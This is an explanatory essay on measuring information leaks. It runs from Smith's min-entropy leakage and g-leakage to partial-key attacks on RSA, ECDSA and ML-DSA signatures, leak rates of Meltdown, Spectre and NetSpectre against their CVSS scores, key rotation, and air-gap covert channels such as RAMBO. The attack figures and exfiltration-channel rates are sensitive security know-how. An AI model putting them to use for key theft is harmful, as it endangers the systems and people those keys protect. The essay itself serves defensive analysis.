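The small message criterion considers how many bits leak, but two leaks of the same length can do very different amounts of harm. Geoffrey Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) demonstrates this with two short programs. Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a program's output reveals about its secret input. When Smith wrote, most researchers in the field measured a leak with Shannon entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to state an unknown value. They took the secret's entropy before anyone saw the output and subtracted the entropy that remained afterwards.

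### Two leaks of about 32 bits

Smith's programs work on a random secret of 8k bits. If k is 32, the secret is the size of a 256-bit key.

The all-or-nothing program checks the last three bits of the key. If they are all zero, it prints the whole key, and otherwise it prints 1. The partial program always prints the last 33 bits of the key.

The all-or-nothing program prints the key one time in eight, which contributes 256 ÷ 8 = 32 bits to the average leak. The rest of the time, an attacker learns only that the last three bits are not all zero, which adds (7/8) × log₂(8/7), or about 0.17 bits. The total is 32.17 bits, against 33 for the partial program, so the partial program is slightly worse by this measure.

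An attacker would much prefer the all-or-nothing program, which reveals the whole key one time in eight. The partial program leaves 223 bits unknown, so the chance of guessing the key in one try is 1 in 2²²³, or about 1 in 10⁶⁷.

Another common measure, the average number of guesses an attacker needs, ranks the programs even more misleadingly. The average is more than six billion times higher for the all-or-nothing program than for the partial one, because seven times out of eight the all-or-nothing program leaves nearly all the possible keys to search. This makes it look far safer, even though it prints the key one time in eight.

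### The chance of a correct guess

Smith's alternative is to start with the harm we want to prevent, which here is that the attacker guesses the secret in one try. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability of its most likely value, since that is the best single guess. After a leak, the vulnerability is the average chance that the best guess is right, taken over all the outputs the attacker might see. Min-entropy leakage compares the two:

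min-entropy leakage = log₂(vulnerability after ÷ vulnerability before).

Each bit of min-entropy leakage therefore doubles the attacker's chance of guessing correctly. If every value of the secret is equally likely and the program is deterministic, the leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs it can produce. The partial program has 2³³ possible outputs and still leaks 33 bits. The all-or-nothing program has 2²⁵³ + 1, so it leaks about 253 bits.

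Smith considers only one guess, although real attackers often get several, because m guesses succeed at most m times as often as the best single guess. If a practical number of guesses has a good chance of success, one guess must have a chance worth worrying about.

Smith also gives an example that the new measure doesn't handle well. A near-complete program prints everything except the last three bits of the key. Like the all-or-nothing program, it leaks 253 bits and lets an attacker guess the key one time in eight, but the threat is different. With eight guesses, an attacker can always get the key from the near-complete program, whereas extra guesses hardly help with the all-or-nothing one. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be more dangerous, because the attacker knows when the key is right and can avoid guessing otherwise. Smith concedes that it is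 difficult to measure such a range of threats precisely with a single number.

### What a guess is worth

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, dealt with this by letting the analyst specify the threat. A gain function g(w, x) gives the attacker's gain from guessing w when the secret is x. It can give credit for getting close to the secret, for guessing part of it or one of its properties, or for guessing it within a given number of tries.

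Without the leak, the attacker picks the guess with the highest expected gain. With the leak, the attacker picks the best guess for each possible output, and the analyst averages the resulting gains over the outputs. The g-leakage is log₂(expected gain with the leak ÷ expected gain without it). If a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, this equals min-entropy leakage.

The table applies three gain functions to Smith's programs. In the last row, a correct guess is worth 1, a wrong guess is worth 0, and staying silent is worth 0.5 because the attacker avoids the alarm and can try again later.

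| Threat | Expected gain with no leak | All-or-nothing program | Near-complete program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 2⁻²⁵⁶ | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Eight guesses | 2⁻²⁵³ | 1/8 | 1 |
| One guess or silence | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.5 |

With the alarm, the near-complete program leaks nothing useful. The attacker's guess would be right only one time in eight, so it is better to stay silent, as it would be without the leak. The all-or-nothing program has a g-leakage of about 0.17 bits, although both programs leaked 253 bits under the one-guess measure.

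### A bound that holds for every secret

A theorem gives a lot of support to people who measure only the channel, although the argument so far might seem to show that nobody can assess a leak without first stating what the attacker wants.

A channel's min-capacity is its largest min-entropy leakage over all probability distributions on the secrets. According to *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016), this is also the largest g-leakage for any gain function and any such distribution. A channel with a min-capacity of 10 bits can therefore multiply an attacker's expected gain by at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, whatever the secret is and whatever the attacker wants from it.

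For a noiseless channel, there is a simple way to see why. Suppose the channel has 1,024 possible outputs. An attacker who can't see the output can pick one at random and act as if it were the real one. This works one time in 1,024, so the attacker without the leak already expects at least 1/1,024 of the gain of an attacker who sees the output. (The argument requires that no guess has a negative gain.)

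For a noisy channel, the analyst finds the highest probability with which any secret produces each output and adds up these probabilities. The sum replaces the 1,024. For Millen's switch, where other users spoil one look in ten, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. One look can multiply the attacker's gain by at most 1.8, as when it raises the chance of guessing a random bit from 50% to 90%. The min-capacity is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits, compared with a Shannon capacity of 0.53 bits.

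This is the kind of guarantee the Orange Book's evaluators needed, since they had to rate a system before anyone knew what secrets it would hold. They could have measured a channel's min-capacity over an hour or a day and promised every buyer the same limit on how much an attacker's prospects would improve. Because min-capacity covers a whole attack rather than a long-run average, it would also have counted the 100 bits that Moskowitz and Kang's channel sends at once before sending only noise.

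The result also makes the choice of measure less important for noiseless channels. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* refers to a long-standing debate over the merits of Shannon entropy and min-entropy, but the Shannon capacity and min-capacity of a noiseless channel are equal. Smith had already proved that the two agree when every secret is equally likely, and wondered whether this was a coincidence, since it doesn't extend to noisy channels.

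The theorem assumes that attackers judge their prospects by the ordinary average of their possible gains. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) allows other ways of averaging and finds that the leakage can then exceed the bound. The bound also has a more basic limit, which applies even to attackers who use the ordinary average.

### Ten bits of a PIN and ten bits of a key

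The theorem limits how many times larger the attacker's gain can become. It says nothing about how large the gain was to begin with.

A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so a blind guess succeeds one time in 10,000. Ten well-chosen bits can split those values into 1,024 groups of nine or ten PINs each. An attacker who learns the right group has a 10.24% chance of guessing the PIN in one try, or about 31% if the cash machine allows three.

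The same ten bits raise the chance of guessing a 256-bit key by the same factor of 1,024, from 1 in 2²⁵⁶ to 1 in 2²⁴⁶. The key is still safe, because a thief testing a trillion keys a second would need more than 10⁵⁴ years on average to find it.

The key's high value doesn't make up for such a small chance of guessing it. If the PIN allows a thief to withdraw £300, ten leaked bits raise the expected theft from 3 pence to about £31. If the key protects £1 billion, the expected theft after the same leak is still far less than a trillionth of a penny. The uncertainty that remains after the leak matters most here. The PIN had only about 13.3 bits to begin with, so about 3.3 remain.

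The bound also stops being useful when the blind guess is already good. If one customer in a hundred chooses the same PIN, a thief who tries that PIN succeeds 1% of the time. Multiplying 1% by 1,024 gives a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. A ten-bit leak is reassuring only if the analyst knows that the secret is hard to guess, which requires knowing something about the secret.

The leakage from several answers is also not always the sum of their separate leakages. Smith compares two kinds of yes-or-no question about a password. A login attempt tests whether a guess is correct, and a faulty program might reveal whether the password is larger than a given value. Each answer alone has a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. But ten well-chosen comparisons can split the possible PINs into 1,024 groups, whereas ten login attempts can split them into only 11, one for each guess and one for everything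 else. The chance of then guessing correctly is 10.24% after the comparisons and 0.11% after the login attempts. An evaluator who added up the leaks would get 10 bits in both cases, although the login attempts together leak only about 3.5.

### Half of one prime

All of these measures assume an attacker with unlimited computing power. Smith thought combining them with the theory of how hard things are to compute would be valuable but challenging. The difficulty is serious for public-key cryptography, in which the owner publishes one key and keeps a related one private.

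In RSA, the public key contains a modulus, which is the product of two secret primes. An attacker with unlimited computing power could factor the modulus to find the primes, so in the information-theoretic sense, the public key leaves no uncertainty about the private key and nothing remains to leak. The work required to factor the modulus protects the private key, and a leak does harm by reducing that work.

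A version of the bound does apply to the attacker's work. An attacker who lacks ten useful bits can try all 1,024 possibilities, so a leak of ten bits can't make an attack more than about 1,024 times faster. For larger leaks, this guarantee becomes too weak to be useful, and the damage depends on which bits leak.

A 2048-bit RSA modulus is normally the product of two 1024-bit primes. The usual file format for the private key stores the primes along with several numbers calculated from them, and takes up more than 9,000 bits. A thief needs only one of the primes, because dividing the modulus by it gives the other. In the 1990s, Don Coppersmith proved that anyone who knows the top half of one prime, 512 bits, can quickly work out the rest.

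The key's effective size is therefore at most 512 bits, although its nominal size is over 9,000. At 1 bit per second, the whole file would take more than two and a half hours to leak, but 512 bits would take less than nine minutes. Compression can also reduce the number of bits a thief needs to steal a model's weights.

The damage depends on which 512 bits leak. Suppose the thief gets the top 256 bits of each prime instead of the top 512 bits of one. Since the thief knows the product of the primes, the top bits of one almost completely determine the top bits of the other. Half the leak is therefore redundant, and Coppersmith's method is about 256 bits short of what it needs to recover the key.

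The 512-bit limit is also approximate. A thief who has only 500 bits can run the calculation for each of the 4,096 possible values of the other 12. A defender who relies on this figure should leave a margin for the bits that a thief can guess.

### Signatures that each leak a little

The RSA example assumes that bits of the key itself leak. Many digital signature schemes have a different weakness, in which each signature can leak a tiny amount of information and the leaks accumulate. Researchers have studied this mostly as a side-channel problem. A malicious program that could read the private key wouldn't need to exploit this weakness, since it could send the key directly.

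ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, is a widely used scheme of this kind. The signer has a long-term private key p and chooses a new random number k, called a nonce, for every signature. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Sleep Reveals the Nonce*, give the relation between them as

p = (s × k − H) ÷ r,

where r and s make up the published signature, H is a number calculated from the message, and the arithmetic is modulo a public number. Only p and k are secret. If a single nonce leaks, anybody can calculate the private key, although not one bit of the key itself has leaked.

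Sometimes a signing key can leak without a covert channel. If a signer uses the same nonce twice, the two signatures give an attacker enough equations to solve for the key. Sony's PlayStation 3 signing key could be recovered because its nonces were predictable.

If only b bits of a nonce leak, each signature rules out all but about 1 in 2ᵇ of the possible private keys. For a 256-bit key, about 32 signatures with 8 leaked bits each, or 64 with 4, are needed before only one key is likely to fit. Sanjaya and Mishra cite earlier results consistent with this estimate, in which 32 to 64 signatures with a few known leading bits were enough. Their own experiments recovered 20 bits of the nonce. If every signature leaked that many, 13 signatures would contain enough information to identify the key.

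An attacker with enough information to determine the key may still be unable to compute it. As the leak per signature gets smaller, the calculation becomes much harder, and the attacker generally needs many more signatures than this estimate suggests. In *LadderLeak*, Aranha, Novaes and colleagues (2020) studied a flaw in several versions of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. The flaw revealed the first bit of each nonce, but not always reliably, so it leaked less than one bit per signature. They still recovered complete keys for two of the smaller ECDSA curves.

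In a talk of the same name, Aranha, Novaes and colleagues (2021) listed the number of signatures each attack used. The last column of the table shows how long a server signing 1,000 messages per second would take to produce that many signatures.

| Size of key | Leak per signature | Signatures used | Time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 bits | 1 bit, no errors | 537 million | 6 days |
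| 192 bits | 1 bit, 1% wrong | 34 billion | 13 months |
| 163 bits | 1 bit, no errors | 8.4 million | 2.3 hours |
| 163 bits | 1 bit, 2.7% wrong | 17 million | 4.7 hours |
| 163 bits | 2 bits | 1,024 | 1 second |

The attack on the 163-bit key used 8.4 million leaked bits when each signature leaked one bit, but only 2,048 when each leaked two. Doubling the leak rate therefore cut the wait from 8.4 million signatures to 1,024, a factor of about 8,000, whereas dividing a fixed number of bits by the rate would predict a factor of two.

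The error rates are harder to compare, because an attacker can reduce computing time by collecting more signatures. The attack that used 34 billion signatures needed less than half the computing hours of the one that used 537 million.

These keys are smaller than the 256-bit ones in common use. *Attacking ECDSA* (Gao and Wang, 2024) lists the records for lattice attacks, the family of methods that need the fewest signatures. Researchers had broken 256-bit keys with 2 leaked bits per signature but not with 1, and 384-bit keys with 3 but not with 2. For 160-bit keys, less than one bit was enough. These records are only what people had managed by 2024, so they aren't safe limits, but they suggest that larger keys can withstand slightly more leakage per signature.

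### One unreliable bit per signature

ML-DSA, the main signature standard that NIST has adopted to resist quantum computers, hides the private key in each signature by adding random numbers to a value that depends on the key. *Less Than a Bit to Rule Them All* (Damm, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) improves on an earlier attack that needs only one leaked bit of this randomness per signature. The improved attack still recovered part of the key when 43% of the leaked bits were wrong, though it needed 170 times as many signatures as with no errors.

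That part of the key is called a subkey. In ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, it is a quarter of the main secret. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025) announced the paper's first version with an estimate that knowing this quarter would reduce the security of the whole key from 128 bits to 84. The revised abstract no longer gives that estimate. In *Descent into Broken Trust*, Schubert, Paskarbeit and colleagues (2026) also recover subkeys and refer to existing methods for recovering the full key from them.

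Here, too, some leaked bits are much more useful to an attacker than others. The attack uses a leaked bit from a fixed position in one of the random numbers, and many of the bits it collects carry no information about the key. Damm and colleagues call the useful ones informative. By Schubert and colleagues' definition, roughly 15% of the leaked bits are informative at position 10 for ML-DSA-44, but only about 1% are at position 14. The channel leaks one bit per signature in both cases, yet the attacker needs about 16 times as many signatures at position 14.

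*Exploiting noisy single-bit leakage in ML-DSA* (Bashiri, Geuenich and Mittmann, 2026) describes attacks that tolerate even higher error rates. They succeed when up to 49% of the leaked bits are wrong and, in the most favourable case, remain practical at 49.9%, where each leaked bit is barely more reliable than a coin toss. With no errors, the attack in that case needs fewer than 1,000 signatures.

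Shannon's theory is a good guide to the effect of this noise. In *Statistical Inference from Noisy Randomness Leakage for ML-DSA Attacks*, Paskarbeit, Schubert and colleagues (2026) tested the BSI attack on ML-DSA-44 at three error rates. The table shows the number of informative bits in each test multiplied by the capacity of a channel with that error rate, calculated with the same formula as for Millen's switch.

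| Leaked bits that are wrong | Informative bits collected | Capacity per leaked bit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40,000 | 0.278 bits | 11,100 bits |
| 40% | 450,000 | 0.029 bits | 13,100 bits |
| 45% | 1,900,000 | 0.0072 bits | 13,700 bits |

The number of leaked bits varies by a factor of nearly 50, but the total information hardly changes. The attack recovered the key in only 53% to 63% of these runs, so the totals are not exact thresholds. They do suggest that, for a given type of leak, an analyst can use its capacity to estimate how long an attack will take, which is a point in favour of measuring rates.

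At an error rate of 49.9%, each leaked bit carries at most about 0.000003 bits of information. A server that signs 1,000 messages per second would then leak at most about 0.003 bits per second, far below the Orange Book's audit threshold of 0.1 bits per second. If the total information needed stays roughly constant here too, an attacker would need a few hundred million signatures, which the server would produce in about four days.

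Schubert and colleagues assume that a bit leaks, regardless of how it is obtained, so their work doesn't show that a thief can easily take ML-DSA keys from real devices. LESS, another new signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, has the same weakness. *A Little LESS Secure* (Hesse, Krahmer and colleagues, 2025) describes an efficient attack on it that also relies on a single bit of the randomness.

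The number of signatures an attacker needs has also fallen quickly. Damm and colleagues' method needed between 500,000 and 2.4 million informative bits to recover a subkey at the higher bit positions. When the leaked bits had no errors, Schubert and colleagues needed between 1,500 and 35,000 across the versions and positions they tested, which is 37 to 68 times fewer. In August 2026, Paskarbeit and colleagues reduced the requirement for noisy leaks by a further 20% to 44% by estimating which leaked bits were wrong and correcting them. The leak was the same throughout, and only the mathematics improved. If an owner limits how many signatures each key may produce based on the best published attack, that limit may therefore be far too high a year later.

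## Meltdown, Spectre and NetSpectre: how a severity score treats leak speed

In January 2018, researchers published two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, that let an attacker directly read keys and anything else in a computer's memory. The attacks on signatures instead work out a key from traces it leaves. Software and hardware makers usually rate such flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores severity from 0 to 10. Meltdown, Spectre and a recent successor have almost the same scores, although they leak at very different rates.

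A modern processor often has to wait several hundred clock cycles for data from memory. While it waits, it guesses what the program will do next and starts on that work, a technique known as speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back to where it was. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that the discarded work still changes the contents of the cache, a small store of recently used data, which affects how long later operations take. An attacker who can influence the guesses and time those operations can learn data that the program should never have read.

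Spectre exposes the memory of the program under attack. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) describes a related flaw in how processors run instructions out of order, which exposes the memory of the operating system's kernel. On most systems, that includes a map of nearly everything in the machine's memory. *NetSpectre* (Schwarz, Lipp and colleagues, 2018) describes a form of Spectre that works across a network, so the attacker doesn't have to run a program on the target.

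Earlier timing attacks could reveal only the calculations that a program actually carried out, so programmers could protect the few routines that handled keys. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) explains that Spectre also puts data at risk when no program is using it. As in a side channel, the victim program is not written to leak data, but the attacker chooses what it leaks, as in a covert channel.

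### From half a megabyte a second to a few bits an hour

The table gives each attack's published leak rate and the time it would need to leak a 256-bit key or a terabyte. It includes Branch Privilege Injection, a newer attack related to Spectre that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in May 2025.

| Attack | Rate | 256-bit key | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown, fastest method | 503 KB/s | 0.06 milliseconds | 23 days |
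| Meltdown, most general method | 123 KB/s | 0.26 milliseconds | 94 days |
| Spectre | about 10 KB/s | 3 milliseconds | 3 years |
| Branch Privilege Injection | 5.6 KiB/s | 6 milliseconds | 5.5 years |
| NetSpectre, local network, faster method | 60 bits/hour | 4.3 hours | 15 million years |
| NetSpectre, local network, slower method | 15 bits/hour | 17 hours | 61 million years |
| NetSpectre, Google's cloud, faster method | about 3 bits/hour | about 4 days | 300 million years |

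Each of these rates depends on the test setup as well as the flaw. Lipp and colleagues measured theirs on one Intel desktop processor and warn that speed depends heavily on the machine. Kocher and colleagues got their 10 kilobytes per second from unoptimised demonstration code. Schwarz and colleagues attacked a program they had written to contain the necessary weakness, so their rates measure how fast a vulnerable server could leak but not how many servers are vulnerable.

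NetSpectre is slow because of network noise. Network delays in the laboratory varied nearly a thousand times as much as the timing difference the attack had to detect, so Schwarz and colleagues took a million measurements for each bit. In the cloud, they took 20 million per bit.

Even the faster local rate is only about 0.017 bits per second, a sixth of the level at which the Orange Book's guideline called for auditing. But an evaluator might have rated the same channel higher. The faster version signals through a part of the processor that powers down when idle. With a cooperating sender, this channel carried 1,000 bits per second on a single machine and about 1 bit per second over the local network. In the complete attack, where the sender is an honest program, it carried one bit per minute. Gligor's method requires testing with two cooperating programs, which would have overstated the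 real attack's rate by a factor of about 60.

The times for the key also assume that the thief knows where in memory to find it. If the thief has only narrowed the location down to one megabyte, Meltdown can copy the whole megabyte in two seconds, and the thief can search the copy later. NetSpectre, at 60 bits per hour, would need 15 years. This is a good argument for caring about rate, because a slow leak works only for somebody who already knows a good deal about the target.

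Operating systems add to this difficulty by loading programs at random addresses. On the Linux systems that Schwarz and colleagues considered, the address has 30 bits of uncertainty, and their attack could find it over a local network in about two hours. The attacker then knows where the program is, but not where the key is inside it.

Schwarz and colleagues argue that the slow rate matters less than it seems, because targeted malware often stays in a network for months, long enough to leak "all data of interest". At 60 bits per hour, 90 days yields about 130,000 bits, enough for 500 keys or eight pages of text. Their claim is reasonable if the attacker wants keys and passwords, but not if the attacker wants a customer database.

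### How CVSS rates a loss of confidentiality

*Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) is the current specification, version 4.0, from FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security teams. The base metrics describe the flaw itself. They are meant to hold at any time and for any user, and they reflect the reasonable worst case. Threat metrics adjust the score for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and environmental metrics for a particular site.

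One base metric rates confidentiality impact as High, Low or None. A flaw rates High if it discloses everything in the affected component, or if it discloses only some restricted information but the disclosure has "a direct, serious impact". CERT/CC's *Confidentiality Impact to the Vulnerable System*, which reproduces the wording, gives the example of an attacker who steals an administrator's password or a web server's private encryption keys. The previous version used the same example, as the *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator* shows.

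The definition of Low does consider the amount of data. It applies if the attacker cannot choose what to take or if the amount or kind of loss is limited. But Low also requires that the disclosure cause no direct, serious loss, so a 32-byte leak can't rate Low if those bytes are the private key of an important server.

Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the eleven base metrics in version 4.0, none of which measures a rate, such as how fast data leaks. Five concern how difficult the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what conditions it needs, what access rights it needs, and whether a user has to take part. The other six rate the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, both for the vulnerable system and for any other systems affected.

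FIRST specifies that Attack Complexity "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker needs, so it does not measure speed. Attack Requirements is slightly more relevant because one of its conditions is a race that the attacker may have to run several times to win, but an attack that needs two attempts gets the same value as one that needs 20 million.

### The published scores

Meltdown and the two original variants of Spectre are each listed at 5.6 under version 3. *CVE-2024-45332* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists Branch Privilege Injection at 5.6 under version 3 and 5.7 under version 4. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), classifies version 3 scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium. Branch Privilege Injection leaks 5.6 kibibytes per second, which matches its version 3 score only by coincidence. Meltdown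 at its fastest leaks nearly 90 times faster but has the same version 3 score.

A flaw that can expose a machine's entire memory can still be rated Medium. The CVE Program's *CVE-2024-45332*, the official record for Branch Privilege Injection, rates the loss of confidentiality as High, the top value. The overall score is lower because the attacker needs local access and an account, the attack is complex and depends on particular conditions, and the flaw doesn't let anyone alter data or shut the system down.

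The public descriptions of that flaw differ more than the scores do. Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, in *Branch Privilege Injection*, trace it to processors that sometimes update their predictions too late to keep users apart. ETH Zurich announced that it affects all Intel processors since 2018 and that quick, repeated attacks can read the entire memory. CyberInsider reports that the researchers' demonstration was 99.8% accurate. If errors affect each byte independently, a 32-byte key would be read correctly about 94% of the time. Intel's advisory, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Researchers Expose New Intel CPU Flaws* (2025), describes the flaw more cautiously, as an exposure that "may allow an authenticated user to potentially enable information disclosure via local access". Intel also issued updates to the processors' built-in code.

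Both descriptions are accurate, but only ETH Zurich's indicates how fast data leaks. An administrator who had only Intel's wording and the score of 5.7 couldn't tell whether a key would leak in milliseconds or weeks.

CVSS scores flaws rather than individual attacks, and NetSpectre uses the same flaw as the first variant of Spectre, so the natural score to look up is still 5.6. But that score assumes the attacker has local access and an account, and NetSpectre needs neither. If a scorer changed only those two metrics, the version 3 formula would raise the score to 6.8. NetSpectre would then rank above Meltdown, even though it leaks data almost a billion times more slowly at the slower of its local-network rates.

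This ranking has some justification. FIRST gives network attacks a higher severity because many more people can reach a flaw over a network than can run a program on the machine. Schwarz and colleagues made a similar argument, calling NetSpectre a "paradigm shift" that extended Spectre to billions of devices that never run an attacker's code. They said vendors had considered such devices safe and had recommended no action. They were right that a device could be at risk without running an attacker's code, but "billions" is the number of devices that might be vulnerable. An attack also needs suitable code in whatever the device exposes to the network, and they did not report finding any in a real server.

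### Reasons to leave the rate out

CVSS handles a short, valuable secret better than the Orange Book did. NetSpectre would have been too slow to need auditing under the Orange Book's 1985 guideline, but CVSS counts the theft of a private key as a High loss however long it takes. This is appropriate if the key stays in use for a year.

There are also good practical reasons to keep speed out of a base score. The score is supposed to stay the same over time and across installations, but leak rates change with both. In one paper, Schwarz and colleagues made NetSpectre four times faster by changing the channel, then found it was about 20 times slower in the cloud. If the score had been based on the first published rate, scorers would have had to revise it whenever someone found a faster method, and owners who relied on the old score might have left a dangerous flaw unfixed.

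FIRST also advises scorers to assume a capable attacker who knows the target well, including its default defences, such as rate limits. A standard limit on requests therefore doesn't make a flaw less severe. Site-specific defences, such as a custom firewall filter, belong in the environmental metrics, where an organisation can also account for how important the system is. This separation resembles Gligor's division of labour between evaluators and accreditors.

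CVSS is not a good measure of value either. A confidentiality rating of High can mean the loss of one web server's key or of the entire memory of a bank's computer, and the base score is the same whether the key protects a hobby site or a payment network. The system's owner can correct for some of this with the environmental metrics, but those don't include a leak rate. FIRST allows organisations to consider other factors alongside the score, and a published leak rate is an obvious one to add.

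### Detection

The leak rate determines which defences have time to work. Meltdown can read a key in less than a tenth of a millisecond, too fast for an administrator to notice and stop it. The only useful response is to fix the flaw, or to keep untrusted programs off the machine until it is fixed.

NetSpectre gives the defender much more time and more to notice. At a million measurements per bit, leaking a 256-bit key takes 256 million measurements. In the slower local version, that is more than 4,000 every second for 17 hours. Schwarz and colleagues accept that ordinary protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic, would easily spot this. They add that an attacker can stay below any alarm threshold by measuring more slowly, which also slows the leak.

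That price is easy to calculate:

time to leak a key = bits in the key × measurements per bit ÷ measurements per second.

If a server lets one source make only 100 measurements per second, leaking the key takes about 30 days. The defender shouldn't rely on having that long, because Schwarz and colleagues could see a difference between bits after about 100,000 measurements. If that many were enough to read each bit correctly, the key would take three days. An attacker with several sources could cut the time further unless the limit applied to their combined total.

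### Replacing keys faster than they leak

A limit on requests is most useful when combined with key rotation, which means replacing keys on a schedule. If the owner replaces a key before a thief has all of it, the thief has to start again.

Replacing it just before the end is not enough. Suppose a 256-bit key leaks at 15 bits per hour and the owner replaces it after 15 hours. The thief has 225 bits and lacks 31, which leaves about two billion possibilities, and a computer can try them all quickly. A safer rule is to keep at least 128 bits unknown, so that

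longest safe life = 128 bits ÷ leak rate.

This gives about 8.5 hours for NetSpectre's slower local rate, just over two hours for the faster one, and nearly two days in the cloud. For Branch Privilege Injection it gives less than three milliseconds, and no practical schedule could keep up with that. Rotation can therefore defeat one attack and is useless against the other, a difference that no CVSS score reflects. (The rule is for keys with no internal structure. An RSA key needs a wider margin, since half of one prime can give away the rest.)

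Rotating a key before a thief has read all of it also keeps the thief from decrypting messages recorded while that key was in use, provided that each new key is independent of the last. Replacing the key after its theft is too late to protect those messages. The new key may also be at a different place in memory, which the thief then has to find.

The owner must also erase the old key, because a thief can keep reading any copy left in memory. This is difficult for keys that protect stored files. Unless someone re-encrypts the files with the new key, the machine must keep the old key to open them, and a thief can still steal it.

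Rotation can also move the problem to another secret. A server that fetches a new key every hour must prove its identity each time, often with a password or another key. If that credential stays in memory for a year, an attacker with a channel of 15 bits per hour can steal it instead of the hourly keys in less than a day. The owner has to replace the credential more often too, or keep it in separate hardware that the vulnerable processor cannot read.

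Keys shared by several machines need an even shorter life. Ten vulnerable servers with the same private key could each leak a different part of it. At 15 bits per hour each, they would leak the whole key in 1.7 hours instead of 17, and its safe life would fall from 8.5 hours to 51 minutes.

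## Keys leaving computers that have no network connection

NetSpectre shows that an attacker can read a computer's memory across a network. Some owners deal with such threats by air-gapping their computers, which means keeping them off the internet and every other outside network. People then have to carry data on and off these computers by hand, for instance on a USB drive. Armed forces keep their most sensitive systems this way. So do stock exchanges, insurers and biomedical manufacturers, according to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*.

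An isolated computer still gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves. According to Hindustan Times, a Bell Labs researcher noticed in 1943 that an oscilloscope in a distant corner of the laboratory jumped whenever a cipher machine scrambled a letter. Bell's engineers then listened to a working army cipher centre from across the street, about 80 feet away, and recovered roughly three-quarters of its messages within a few hours. That was a side channel, since nobody had tampered with the machines. Malware on an isolated computer can use the same emissions as a covert channel to send data that the computer would never give off by accident, such as a stored key.

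Researchers have studied ways of getting data out of air-gapped systems for over 25 years, according to *Talking to the Airgap* (2025). The most prolific is Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, whose group has built channels from components and signals including cooling fans, hard disks, keyboard lights and screen brightness. Three of the group's channels cover nearly the whole range of speeds.

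### Heat, ultrasound and radio

The slowest channel uses heat. *BitWhisper* (Guri et al., 2015) tested pairs of ordinary desktop computers in two offices. One computer could warm its neighbour by up to 4°C, enough to carry 1 to 8 bits per hour over up to 40 centimetres. The first degree of warming took three minutes to register when the computers stood side by side, but about 25 minutes when they were on a table in the middle of a room.

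In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) sent data by ultrasound from a computer's loudspeaker to a smartwatch, testing distances of 1 to 9 metres at 5, 20 and 50 bits per second. With a laptop as the sender, transmission at 5 bits per second had no errors at any distance. Results at 50 bits per second were erratic, with 12.5% of bits wrong at 6 metres, none wrong at 7, a complete loss of signal at 8, and none wrong at 9.

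These figures probably come from very short messages. Apart from the complete losses, every error rate in the laptop test is close to a multiple of 1/24, which suggests that each test sent about 24 bits. If so, a result of 0% means only that 24 bits in a row arrived correctly, which would happen about one time in 20 even if 12% of bits went wrong on average. It is safer to base estimates on 5 bits per second, which Guri calls the most reliable choice.

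The fastest of the three uses radio waves from a computer's memory. In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) tested three desktop computers with a software-defined radio as the receiver. At 100 bits per second, the signal carried 7 metres without errors. At 200, it carried 4.5 metres with 3–4% of bits wrong, and at 1,000, 3 metres with 2–4% wrong. At 5,000 and above, the error rate was mostly over 5%, and Guri considered those speeds less effective.

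An error rate of a few per cent does little to protect a key. With 3% of bits wrong, a 256-bit key arrives with about eight errors. If the sender repeats every bit five times and the receiver takes the majority value, there is a 94% chance that the whole key is right. At 1,000 bits per second, this takes 1.3 seconds instead of 0.26.

### How the papers argue that a slow channel matters

Home internet connections are many thousands of times faster than RAMBO, so none of these channels looks alarming from its rate alone. The researchers therefore tend to report how long a channel takes to leak particular things. Guri lists a 128-bit password, a 4,096-bit RSA key, 10,000 bits of biometric data, a small image and a short document, and concludes that RAMBO can leak "relatively brief information over a short period". The SmartAttack paper has no such list. The table uses most of the RAMBO sizes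 for all three channels and adds the 256-bit key from earlier sections.

| Secret | Bits | BitWhisper, 8 bits/hour | SmartAttack, 5 bits/s | SmartAttack, 50 bits/s | RAMBO, 100 bits/s | RAMBO, 1,000 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | 128 | 16 hours | 26 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 256-bit key | 256 | 32 hours | 51 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
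| RSA key | 4,096 | 21 days | 14 minutes | 82 seconds | 41 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Small image | 25,000 | 130 days | 83 minutes | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 25 seconds |
| Short document | 40,000 | 208 days | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 40 seconds |

(The original table gives 41.96 seconds for the RSA key at the lowest speed, which should be 40.96. All these times are simply size divided by rate, so they leave out the extra bits that a real transmission needs for synchronisation and error checking.)

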